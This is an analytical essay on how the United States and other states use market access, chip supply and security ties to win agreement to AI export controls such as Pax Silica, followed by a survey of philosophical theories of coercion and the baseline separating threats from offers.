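# Agreement to AI Controls Won by Economic Leverage: Threats, Offers and Voluntary Consent between States

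## What states are asked to agree to, and what is used to win their agreement

AI controls are rules that limit who may obtain, use or pass on advanced AI chips, computing power, AI models or the technology behind them. Governments adopt them mainly to keep rivals from gaining military and intelligence advantages. The United States started blocking sales of advanced processors to China in 2022 (Ang, *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, 2025) and has since tried to get other governments to join it.

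States seek agreement to AI controls partly by argument and partly by leverage, the power to win agreement by granting, withholding or withdrawing something the other state needs. A small country that accepts a set of controls to keep its supply of chips has agreed to them in some sense, but philosophers and international lawyers have long disagreed about what sense that is and how much such an agreement is worth.

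### The controls, and why one country's are not enough

The basic tool is the export licence. When a chip company gets an order from abroad, it checks the chip, the buyer and the destination against its government's lists. If the lists cover the sale, the company must apply for permission, which officials can refuse.

Licences for hardware leave a gap, because a company that cannot buy a restricted chip may still be able to rent time on one over the internet from a data centre in another country. A government that wants to control who uses the chips therefore has to regulate data centres as well. The Biden administration went furthest in this direction with its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which set rules on access to computing power worldwide. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the framework provoked a backlash from allies and partners, and President Trump rescinded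 it.

Other controls restrict suppliers. A government may keep a rival country's equipment out of its telecom networks and data centres, or ask friendly governments to do the same. Governments usually describe this as using "trusted" vendors.

All of these controls are easier to get around if only one country has them. Suppose the United States forbids its firms to sell a certain chip-making machine to China. If a Japanese or Dutch firm makes something comparable, it can take the order, and the Americans lose the sale without denying China the machine. Trade lawyers call this backfilling. The trade-law commentary *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) names Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea as the allies Washington probably has most in mind. Controls can also fail through diversion, in which a buyer in a third country acquires chips lawfully and then passes them on. According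 to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Washington's chip controls have helped to keep American AI companies in the lead, though Chinese competitors have found workarounds that narrow the gap.

Geography adds to the problem, because chip designs, the machines that make chips and the ports that ship them may all lie in different countries, as Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, has pointed out. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), relays his remark and gives the standard example of ASML, the Dutch company that holds the advanced lithography technology chipmakers use to print circuits. Governments worried about the safety of AI, rather than its strategic value, reach the same view. The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) say that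 no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

### Three levers

Market access is the most familiar source of leverage. A government can admit foreign goods, tax them or shut them out, and the United States, the European Union and China all have markets big enough for exporters to care. The United States mostly uses this leverage through tariffs, while the EU uses regulation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It puts direct pressure on firms and doesn't ask foreign governments to sign anything, but those governments come under indirect pressure when their exporters would rather follow one set of rules than two. The Act is mostly about how people build and use AI systems, so it is only marginally an AI control.

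Chip supply is the form of leverage most specific to AI. American companies design the leading AI chips, and the US government decides which countries may have them, how many, and on what conditions. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US also claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, so a Korean factory can need an American licence to sell to a Chinese customer.

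Security guarantees are promises to defend another state, backed by troops, bases and arms. The United States has by far the most leverage of this kind, and four of the six governments that joined it in the first Pax Silica signing, described below, are treaty allies: Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. There is less evidence that this lever has been used than for the other two. American officials have described tariffs and export rules in writing as tools for aligning allies on AI, but the same passages do not mention troops. The omission proves little either way, since a government that depends on American protection will take that into account before quarrelling with Washington, even if no one reminds it.

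China also has leverage, since it supplies about 90% of the world's processed rare earths, which are used in semiconductors and magnets. Ang describes Beijing's export controls on these minerals as its answer to the American chip restrictions. In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their export catalogue with 40 new entries, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited entries include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical information infrastructure. The restricted entries include designs for chips with stacked components.

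The draft is narrower than that list may suggest. It would cover a company that deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but AsiaOne notes that it leaves out access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which is how most foreign customers use Chinese models. It also excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Consultation ran until 15 November, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, pending the final rules. The commerce ministry presented the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. As written, the draft looks designed to stop valuable technology leaking out, and it contains no demands on foreign governments. But officials can grant or refuse licences, so a country that has come to rely on restricted Chinese technology would have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

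Each lever can be used as a reward or a penalty. Whether a use is an offer or a threat depends on what the other state would have had without it, which is hard to determine.

### Reward and penalty in the US Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its approach in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. In its online summary of the plan, the White House openly called it imperative that the United States "leverage this advantage into an enduring global alliance", referring to the country's lead in data centres, computing hardware and models.

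As a reward, the United States is to export its full range of AI technology, from hardware to standards, "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", in wording quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk. The State Department is to draw up a diplomatic plan with the departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy to "induce key allies to adopt complementary AI protection systems and export controls".

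The penalties appear in a passage headed "Align Protection Measures Globally", which BusinessGhana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China* quotes in full. Washington is to urge its partners and allies to adopt American controls "and not backfill". If they do backfill, the United States should use "tools such as the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs" to bring about closer alignment. A secondary tariff is a duty on one country's goods because of its dealings with another.

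"If they do" can only sensibly mean "if they backfill". Read strictly, the threat does not cover an ally that writes no controls of its own but whose companies stay out of the Chinese market. Lawyers have mostly read it more broadly. The law firm Davis Polk understood the tools to apply wherever trading partners diverge from American control frameworks. Baker McKenzie's *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order Mean* described a "carrot and stick" plan under which allies either adopt matching controls or face American rules on their products and punitive tariffs. A commentary in the National Law Review warned companies in countries without US-aligned controls to expect possible retaliation, such as a cap on the number of AI chips the country may import for its data centres.

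The difference affects whether an ally was free to refuse. On the narrow reading, an ally can decline to legislate without penalty as long as its companies do not sell into the gap, while on the broad reading it is penalised for refusing. In practice the narrow reading probably becomes the broad one, because a government with no export controls has few legal means of stopping its companies from taking an order.

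The Plan is a statement of policy and, as BusinessGhana's article points out, gives little detail on how the alliance would come about. It does recommend building coalitions of willing countries without waiting for consensus in formal treaty bodies, and five months later the administration had such a coalition.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led grouping meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven governments signed its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, in Washington in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington technology-policy institute ITIF, gives 25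 signatories by August 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after the June summit. A further statement on AI opportunity, with looser aims, has 35 signatories.

Signing commits a country to very little. Singapore's digital ministry called the text "non-binding" two days after the summit (MDDI, 2025), and the European Commission has confirmed this. In the text, the signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". In the clause closest to AI controls, they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their respective policies to protect sensitive technologies from undue access, influence or control, so each government keeps its own rules. There is no common list of restricted goods, no deadline and no penalty for a signatory that does nothing. The signatories write "we will" in only one sentence, which is about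 supply and says they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology.

That sentence is also the best guide to what countries hope to get. A computing professor whom Ang interviewed thought Singapore would gain a say in joint ventures in chip production, some protection against supply shocks, and access to the latest AI technology. Signatories also get help with buying American AI products, which the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* calls "concierge" services. According to the same analysis, foreign companies appear unable to join the consortia that sell those products, which makes the deal less attractive to partners with industries of their own.

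The funding is less certain. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that this announcement did not mean the money had been appropriated, and its reporters could not establish from public records how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also invited bids for a cargo-verification system worth up to $50 million, starting in Panama, which Helberg had named in June as one of the countries about to join.

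Ten of the members, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. It sorts what needs protecting into sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, proposes five working groups and calls for stronger enforcement of national technology controls, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The State Department described it as "a common baseline and a path to act on it". 观察者网 noted that it still contains no shared control list or binding export regime. Some EU member states nevertheless worried that its broad terms could limit Europe's freedom to regulate.

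The government that issued the Declaration had put its penalties for backfilling in writing five months before the first signing. A finance or trade minister deciding whether to sign would have read that document as well as the Declaration, which on its own looks like an invitation with some benefits attached.

### Why anyone wants the signature

Washington works hard to collect signatures even though signing commits a state to little. It does so partly because working groups need members, and partly because of the standing of consent in relations between states.

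No legislature sits above governments, so the usual explanation of why a rule binds a state is that the state accepted it. A treaty creates no obligations for a country that has not agreed to it. Governments that agree on little else defend this idea. When the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they recognised "the principle of state consent" as of paramount importance, according to the text Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They invoked it against the International Criminal Court, arguing that a body should not exercise power over states that never accepted it. But if lack of consent is a good reason to reject a rule, a state that has consented can no longer give that reason.

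A state that consents to AI controls takes on obligations, and other states can demand that it meet them and complain if it doesn't. A non-binding declaration creates only a weak obligation. It imposes no legal duty, but a government that has praised cooperation on enforcement will find it awkward to refuse when a partner asks it to cooperate. The obligation becomes stronger if the government then writes controls into its own law, because its companies must obey them whether or not the original text was binding.

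Agreement also serves as evidence that nobody imposed the rule. The San Francisco signatories presented their participation as voluntary, describing themselves as "aligned partners" acting in defence of the "prosperity and independence of our peoples". Critics dispute this. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, dismissed the group as an exclusive small circle. Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) cites a Euronews report that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". Tao writes for another Chinese state paper with an obvious interest in the dispute, but the French complaint is more troubling for Washington because France belongs to a union that signed, whereas China is an outsider.

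A government may consent without its public's support. The Philippine government agreed to host a large industrial hub under Pax Silica, on a site about the size of 3,000 football fields, and diplomats count this as the country's agreement. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that more than 70 organisations formed a network against the hub, citing strain on water and power and the displacement of Indigenous Ayta people.

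Treating a state's agreement as binding, or as proof that the rule was not forced on it, assumes that the state could have said no. A government may sign because it likes the rule, wants the chips, fears the tariff, or has a mix of reasons that even its own ministers could not separate. The signature looks the same in every case. If the government signed mainly because of the leverage, is it still fair to treat its agreement in either way?

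## Threats, offers and the baseline that separates them

Philosophers writing about coercion mostly discuss individuals, such as a robber and a passer-by, an employer and a worker, or a drowning swimmer and the owner of the only boat in sight. Nearly all of them start from Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". Earlier thinkers such as Hobbes and Kant had used the word mainly for what a state does with police and prisons. Nozick took up the narrower case in which one party gets another to choose something by announcing what will happen otherwise. His account matters here because governments often try to win agreement to AI controls this way.

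### Nozick's seven conditions

Nozick began with a definition by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and repaired it each time a counterexample broke it. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a set of teaching notes, follows the repairs. In the final version, a proposer coerces a recipient into not doing some action, A, if and only if:

1. The proposer threatens to bring about some consequence if the recipient does A, and knows that this is a threat.
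2. That consequence makes A substantially less attractive to the recipient than it was before.
3. The proposer chose the consequence partly because it makes A worse for the recipient.
4. The recipient does not do A.
5. The recipient holds back partly to avoid the consequence, or to make it less likely.
6. The recipient knows that the proposer has made the threat.
7. The recipient believes that doing A and suffering the consequence would be worse for them than giving in, and the proposer believes that the recipient sees it that way.

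Nozick's wording is about stopping people from acting, but he meant it to cover getting them to act as well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. When one government presses another to adopt an AI control, the act being prevented (A) is going without the control.

Coercion requires that the recipient know of the threat. If someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" and means to shoot, the listener may have noticed a loose rock overhead, take the words as friendly advice and stand still. That listener acts out of caution and is not coerced. The recipient must also comply because of the threat. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a robbery victim who believes the gun is a fake and hands over the money out of pity.

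The condition about the proposer's reasons replaced a simpler one, that the proposer wants the recipient to comply. Proposers usually do, but a robber who has bet a friend that the victim will refuse hopes for a refusal, and a victim who pays out of fear still pays because of a threat. The last condition excludes remarks like "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." This gives the other person no reason to go on talking, but they do not expect to be worse off for having talked, and Nozick did not think the remark coerced anyone.

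Suppose Washington threatens an ally with tariffs, and the ally then adopts export controls on chips. If its cabinet had already decided on the controls for its own security, then on Nozick's account Washington did not coerce it, even though the threat was real. If the ally refuses and pays the tariff, Washington did not coerce it either, because Nozick counts a threat as coercion only if it succeeds. Most later writers agree, though some, such as the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, use a separate word, "coerciveness", for the quality of the attempt. That distinction is useful because whether a threat succeeds may depend only on the recipient's mood, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, or, between two allies, on who won the last election.

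Everything on the list depends on the word "threatens", which the list does not explain. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), the philosopher Scott Anderson finds that a bookseller who raises prices may well meet the conditions that concern the proposer alone. The bookseller announces that a customer who doesn't pay won't get the book, intends the customer to know this and expects it to affect the customer's choice. Any account of coercion therefore needs a way to separate threats from offers.

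### Threats, offers, mixed proposals and warnings

Threats and offers both make what one party does conditional on what the other does. A mugger could say "Your money or your life", but so could a drug company selling a cure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates threats from offers by comparing the proposed outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in.

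A robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her unless she hands over her valuables. This is a threat because people normally keep their valuables without being hurt, so refusing would leave her worse off than normal. A travel agent who tells a customer that she won't get a holiday unless she pays is making an offer, because going without a free holiday is normal.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner compared three values from the recipient's point of view: *n* for the baseline, *a* for accepting and *b* for refusing. In an offer, accepting is better than the baseline and refusing leaves the recipient at it (*a* > *b* = *n*). In a threat, both are worse than the baseline, and refusing is worse than accepting (*n* > *a* > *b*). In a third kind of proposal, accepting is better than the baseline and refusing is worse (*a* > *n* > *b*), as in a demand to kill someone for £100 or be killed. Steiner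 called these "throffers", though "mixed proposal" is a plainer name. Since refusing leaves the recipient below the baseline, a mixed proposal always contains a threat.

The philosopher Robert Stevens thought Steiner's inequalities too coarse. Suppose a man threatens to kill a cow's owner unless the owner trades it for a handful of beans. The owner would rather keep the cow and be left alone than face either option, so Steiner's test classes the proposal as a pure threat, although it plainly includes an offer. Stevens compared each option with what it would have been worth had the man said nothing. The beans make giving up the cow slightly better and the death threat makes keeping it far worse, so the proposal combines an offer with a threat. A government that threatens a tariff often makes a similarly mixed proposal by adding a small inducement.

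An invented example shows how much depends on *n*. A small state buys its advanced chips from a large one, and its overall position today is worth 100. The large state asks it to adopt an AI control, such as a ban on reselling the chips. The ban would reduce the small state's trade and leave it at 95. If it refuses, the large state will stop selling it chips, which would leave it at 80.

If the sales would otherwise have continued, the baseline is 100. Refusing leaves the small state 20 worse off and accepting leaves it 5 worse off, so the proposal is a threat. But if the large state had already decided, for reasons of its own, to keep scarce chips at home, and then considered an exception for countries that ban resale, the baseline is 80. Refusing leaves the small state there and accepting leaves it 15 better off, so the same proposal is an offer. If the large state had planned to reduce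 sales, not end them, leaving the small state at 90, the proposal is mixed, because refusing leaves the small state 10 worse off and accepting leaves it 5 better off.

| Baseline | Accepting (95) | Refusing (80) | Kind of proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 worse | 20 worse | Threat |
| 90 | 5 better | 10 worse | Mixed proposal |
| 80 | 15 better | No change | Offer |

Accepting beats refusing by 15 in every row, so a sensible cabinet always accepts. Steiner concluded more generally that the pull of a proposal depends on the gap between accepting and refusing, whatever the baseline. A minister who says afterwards that the country had no real choice is referring to that gap of 15, and could truthfully say the same about an offer.

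The gap does matter in another way, because a tiny one coerces nobody. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, sets a threshold that it must reach. "Your money or your life" reaches it, and "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" does not. Zimmerman has no clear view of an intermediate case, a demand for $199 under threat of having ink thrown on a $200 white blazer, and doubts that much precision is possible. Losing fifteen per cent of its whole position would surely be enough to coerce a country, but losing one licence might not be.

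Warnings, like threats, tell the recipient that something bad will follow, but Nozick distinguished the two by the speaker's reason for bringing it about. For example, an employer might announce before a union vote that the plant will close if the union wins. This is a threat if the employer would rather stay open, or does not much care, and commits to closing in order to sway the vote. It is a warning if the employer really prefers to close a unionised plant and makes the announcement only to keep the workers informed. The hard case, according to *Coercion: Nozick*, is the employer who really would close but makes the announcement to scare the workers. For Nozick this may still be a warning, because only the announcement, not the closure, is meant to deter. Critics may doubt that the distinction can be drawn this finely.

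The same doubt applies to a government that says it will restrict chip sales to any country without resale controls. If it would do so in any case, because it expects the chips to leak, it is giving a warning. If it chose the restriction partly to make holding out worse for those countries, it is making a threat. Governments will often have both motives, and these cases count as threats because Nozick's condition is met even if worsening the alternative is only part of the proposer's reason.

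### Four ways to set the baseline

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Each adjective can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) is the usual starting point for later work, separated these meanings into three tests, which *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) sets out. The statistical test uses the expectation baseline, which is what was likely to happen to the recipient without the proposal. The moral test uses the moral baseline, which is what the recipient had a right to. The phenomenological test depends on how the proposal looks and feels to the recipient, given what the recipient had come to expect, regardless of the facts or the recipient's rights.

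Harry Frankfurt objected that what normally happens is an unstable baseline. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they were last week, but this is a poorer offer, not a threat. Frankfurt proposed asking instead what would have happened had the proposer never intervened. On its own, this test would make nearly every refusal to help innocent, so he added an exception for a proposer who has the recipient "in his power". According to *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), this requires that the recipient cannot readily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious loss of welfare, and faces an unfair or improper price for it.

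Nozick's best-known test case is a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain task. Compared with what normally happens, the proposal is an offer, because the slave would otherwise be beaten. It is a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, since the owner should never beat him or own him. Subtracting the owner and his beatings also makes the proposal a threat, while subtracting only the day's announcement makes it an offer. Much of the dispute over subtraction is about how much of the proposer to remove.

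The drug supplier case gives the opposite result. The supplier sells an addict a dose for $20 every day, but today he will sell it only if the addict also does something disagreeable. In one version, the addict has to beat somebody up. Compared with a normal day, the addict loses the dose by refusing, so the proposal is a threat. On the moral baseline it is an offer, because nobody has a right to illegal drugs. The addict would also have no dose if the supplier were absent, so that baseline would make the proposal an offer too, except that the addict depends on the supplier, needs the drug and faces an improper price. Frankfurt's exception therefore applies, and the proposal is a threat.

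In the last case, a rescuer will pull a drowning person out of the water for $10,000. The swimmer will drown without the rescuer, so the proposal looks like an offer, at least where strangers do not normally save people. If the rescuer has a duty to help, the proposal is a threat to withhold what the swimmer has a right to. Whether the rescuer has that duty is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if there is no such duty, a moral account implies that the rescuer can charge a ruinous sum for an easy, riskless rescue without threatening anyone.

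| Case | What normally happens | What the proposer owes | Without the proposer's intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave owner | Offer | Threat | Threat, if the daily beatings go too |
| Drug supplier | Threat | Offer | Offer, but a threat under Frankfurt's exception |
| Rescuer | Offer, where rescue is rare | Threat, if there is a duty to rescue | Offer, but a threat under Frankfurt's exception |

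The table has no column for how the recipient sees the proposal because that depends on the recipient. A slave who has never known anything but slavery may welcome the owner's proposal as a kindness, which is a good reason not to rely on the phenomenological test alone.

Most people feel that the slave owner and the supplier are both making threats, but neither what normally happens nor what the proposer owes gives that answer for both. When these two baselines conflict, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the world without beatings and the addict prefers the $20 dose, so both face threats. Critics asked why the recipient's preference should count only when the baselines disagree. Michael Gorr let it count in every case, with awkward results. Workers would like to be paid without working, so on Gorr's criteria an employer who proposes to sack idlers would apparently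 be coercing them. Nozick's rule is less generous to recipients, but it would still benefit smaller states. Wherever custom and entitlement differ, a large state's proposal would be measured against whichever baseline the smaller state prefers, so more of its proposals would count as threats.

The invented chip example has the same structure as the drowning case. The small state is on course for 80 if it doesn't accept, may be entitled to 100, and can get 95 by accepting. Accepting would leave it better off than it otherwise expects to be, but worse off than it may have a right to be.

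### Whether "coercive" already means "wrong"

Most of the philosophical argument since Nozick has been about the moral baseline. *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett 2018) illustrates the case for it with two examples. A private pharmacist sells an urgently needed medicine for $50, a fair and affordable price. A public pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the same medicine free, demands $50 for it. The customer's predicament and the sum are the same in both cases, but only the corrupt pharmacist's customer could reasonably ask for the money back on the ground that the payment was coerced. The cases differ because that customer has a right to free medicine, which is a moral fact.

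The same reasoning distinguishes the robber, who proposes to take something the victim has a right to, from the shopkeeper, who only proposes to keep the goods. It also explains why some threats seem unobjectionable. A coach may threaten latecomers with laps, and a prosecutor may threaten further charges that the evidence supports. *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) argues that it is no accident that the threatened act in such cases is itself permissible.

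Wertheimer built these ideas into a two-part test, drawn from American and common-law cases on contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and medical consent. A proposal coerces only if it is wrongful, meaning that the proposer will make the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, and only if it leaves the recipient no reasonable choice but to give in. A threat to trample someone's flowers is wrongful, but it cannot coerce them into murder, because they can reasonably refuse. Someone in a genuine emergency has no reasonable choice but to accept help, yet a fair offer of help is still not coercive. In the chip example, the large state coerces only if the small state had some claim to keep receiving chips, for instance under a supply agreement. Without such a claim the moral baseline is 80, even though the country loses a fifth of its position.

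Zimmerman thinks a moral definition of coercion gets the order of argument backwards. Socialists and free-market liberals have long argued over whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve, and both sides have assumed that such coercion would count against capitalism. Under a moral definition it could not, because the two sides would have to settle whether the arrangement is unjust before they could say whether it is coercive, and "at that point who would care?" The same objection applies to AI controls. Critics who say that Washington did wrong *because* it coerced its partners would first have to prove the wrong, and the charge of coercion would then add nothing.

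Zimmerman also holds that coercion is bad because it takes away freedom. Once the highwayman's victim faces the choice, he does what he most wants to do, since he would rather lose his purse than his life, but he does not want to face that choice at all. An explanation based only on the robber's breach of duty leaves this out. Moral definitions also fit badly with ordinary talk about the law. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be entirely in the right, but most people would still say that the officer is coercing the gunman.

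Defenders of the moral baseline reply that when we say somebody coerced a promise out of somebody else, we usually want to conclude that the proposer did wrong, that the recipient is not fully to blame, or that it would be wrong to hold the recipient to the promise. Pressure alone supports none of these conclusions, as the two pharmacists show. The question "who would care?" also has an answer. A moral account first has to settle whether it would be wrong to carry out the threat, for example by breaking a supply agreement, and the answer helps to settle whether the promise binds. Someone who accuses Washington of coercion would then have to name what the partner had a right to, which seems fair to ask.

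The moral baseline needs a supplement to deal with blackmail. It is legitimate to report a crime to the police, but not to threaten to report it unless the criminal enrols in a clinical trial. Kiener notes that some moral accounts therefore also condemn proposals that improperly tie a legitimate act to an unrelated demand. This could matter a great deal for tariffs, because a government may be free to raise a duty on furniture and still do wrong by tying the duty to a rule about chips. However, governments often trade one subject off against another, and there is no settled test for when such a link is improper.

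Non-moral accounts of the baseline also have problems. Zimmerman always uses what normally happens, or some other morally neutral comparison, and so has to concede that the slave owner makes an offer. He adds that the offer is coercive because the owner actively keeps the slave from something better. An editor of the journal that published the paper tested this account with two stories about a car. In one, P steals a car that Q needs for work and offers to return it if Q does an unpleasant chore. In the other, Q had stolen the car from P years earlier, and P takes it back and makes the same proposal. The stories differ only in who has the right to the car. Zimmerman is unsure about the second and suggests that if the theory explains enough, we may have to give up a few intuitions. But if P is not coercing Q in the second story, a non-moral account has no obvious way to explain why.

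The best example on the non-moral side comes from the philosopher Daniel Lyons. A donor who has given money to a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The demand is just and the donor was never obliged to give, but Zimmerman still calls this a coercive threat. It is probably the case in this literature closest to what powerful states do. They want other states to accept a rule that they believe is good for everyone, and they threaten to withdraw something they think they never had to give. People who think the donor coerces the college will tend to think the same of the state, and a definition is unlikely to change their minds.

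Garnett answers that "coercion" covers two ideas. One concerns rights and obligations, and for that purpose the moral account is broadly correct. The other concerns being subject to someone else's will, which is one way a life can go badly. For example, a woman might tell a man who cannot imagine life without her that she will leave unless he breaks with his religious community. She has every right to leave, but he is subject to her will, and that is bad for him whether or not she wrongs him. Kiener makes the related point that a threat to break someone's windows may be wrongful interference without being serious enough to invalidate their consent to a contract, since they could refuse and claim compensation for the glass.

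The moral baseline and Wertheimer's two-part test are therefore the right tools for deciding whether to hold a state to its agreement, and their dependence on prior judgements of right is an acceptable drawback. But we can decide whether one state has brought another under its control without first finding that it did wrong.

### Coercion as the power to enforce

All these accounts focus on what a proposal does to the recipient's options. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, starts with the coercer. On this view, which Anderson presents as a return to the older tradition, a coercer has or creates a large advantage in power over someone and uses it to constrain what that person can do. The central cases are arrest, imprisonment, and violence or the threat of it. Coercion works mainly by prevention, since someone who can block nearly everything a person might do can make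 one particular act practically necessary.

Anderson's main objection to Nozick is that his seven conditions for coercion take the credibility of a threat for granted. Suppose Smith demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash Jones's car. Nozick requires only that Jones pay partly to make the smashing less likely. Anderson asks why Jones cannot lock the car in a garage or hit back, what Smith would lose by carrying out the threat, and why the police or the courts are no help. If Jones could easily have avoided the harm and paid anyway, Smith probably did not coerce him, whatever Jones felt.

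The answers to those questions vary widely among governments under pressure. China could respond to American chip controls with controls on rare earths, but few countries have anything comparable. It also matters how much carrying out a threat would hurt the country making it, since a tariff harms that country's own importers and consumers. Anderson remarks that states, like mafias, are in the business of making threats. They therefore have a reason to carry out a threat that Smith and most other people lack, which is to make their next threat credible.

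Anderson is cautious about calling economic pressure coercion. Refusing to trade can amount to coercion when one seller, or a few acting together, can cut someone off from something basic that they need for a wide range of activities, such as food, water, land, housing, banking, medical care or work. Where there are many sellers, an economic threat is mostly an inconvenience. Anderson also excludes cases where people are responsible for their own weakness. Finding a man at the bottom of a hole is different from digging the hole and pushing him in. A state that built its data centres around one foreign supplier might or might not be responsible for its own weakness, depending on whether it could have chosen another supplier.

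The account is attractive because it needs no baseline and makes sense of unspoken pressure. For Anderson, the law against murder coerces even if it changes nobody's behaviour. On this account, power alone is not coercion. A large man and a small woman can deal as equals as long as he does not exploit his ability to overpower her. This seems right for military alliances too. A protector does not coerce its ally by having the bigger army, but it may start to when it hints that it could withdraw its troops.

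The weakness of Anderson's account is that it is built around violence, and most economic leverage falls well short of that. A tariff that costs a country one per cent of its income disables nobody, so the country's complaint of coercion will usually fail on this account, even when the tariff is plainly unfair and plainly the reason the country signed. Anderson's test is therefore a poor way to decide whether to hold a state to its agreement, but it is a useful check on loose claims that a state had "no choice". Anderson also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion, so its doubts about baselines come partly from a defender of a rival account.

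### Doing without the word

Some writers would drop the concept of coercion. Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, surveys American law on crimes, confessions, searches and other areas, and argues that "coercion" has no reasonably determinate meaning in any of them. Courts that allow coercion as a defence require an immediate threat of death or serious injury. They do not explain why a harm that is certain to come next month should count for less than one that is doubtful today, or whether a threat to someone's livelihood might be enough. Wright thinks the search for a definition distracts from what matters.

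In *Which are the offers you can't refuse?*, O'Neill (1991) argues that testing definitions of coercion on examples, as philosophers do, works only if everyone agrees about the examples. But socialists see coercion in the wage bargain and liberals do not, so each side can challenge the other's definition with a case that the other side will not accept.

Both complaints have merit, and the donor and the college illustrate O'Neill's. But a court or a foreign ministry that stopped using the word would still have to decide what the recipient stood to lose by refusing, whether the proposer was entitled to impose that loss, and what else the recipient could have done. Those are roughly Wertheimer's questions. The sceptics have shown that the label settles little, and an argument about AI controls can often do without it. The baseline is harder to avoid, because what a state stood to lose can only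 be judged by comparison with one.

### From persons to states

Some theories of coercion between individuals apply to governments better than others. Frankfurt came to think that a threat coerces only if it creates a desire the victim cannot resist, as when someone is so terrified of bees that they would do anything to avoid a single sting. Cabinets have no will of that kind, since their members disagree and they sign agreements for several reasons at once. Nozick's condition that the recipient gives in partly to avoid the threatened consequence is hard to apply, because it is unclear whether the trade minister's reasons or the defence minister's should count. Wertheimer's question about whether the recipient had a reasonable choice is easier to apply, because an outsider can largely answer it from trade figures and treaties without knowing how anyone felt.

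The expectation baseline also applies to states, but it has a flaw. As the slave case shows, mistreatment that goes on long enough becomes normal. If a government has kept up a punitive tariff for five years, its proposal to lift the tariff in return for an AI control counts as an offer when measured against what normally happens. The moral baseline is the natural remedy, but it requires some agreement about what states owe one another. Hobbes thought that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", at least when a person makes them to stay alive and no sovereign forbids them. No sovereign stands over states, so a hard-headed diplomat might conclude that forced treaties are valid too, though few governments would accept that argument about a treaty forced on them.

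Conditional funding within federal countries is an intermediate case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of highway funding that depends on states passing particular laws, which ties an ordinary benefit to an unrelated demand. The recipient is itself a government, with a legislature that can refuse, and the proposer is only withholding money. The case resembles that of the donor and the college on a larger scale, but unlike Malaysia and the United States, both sides answer to the same constitution and courts.

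The largest difference is that the people who suffer from a state's refusal are mostly not the people who decide. A tariff hurts exporters and their workers, and a chip ban hurts companies and universities, but a minister decides whether to sign. Anderson discusses the same problem in kidnapping, where the criminal has power over the hostage but makes the demand of someone else. If that person acts as the hostage's agent, Anderson says, the kidnapper coerces the hostage, and the agent's act is a necessity only insofar as it is on the hostage's behalf. Someone with a duty to protect the hostage is in much the same position, but someone who pays out of self-interest is not.

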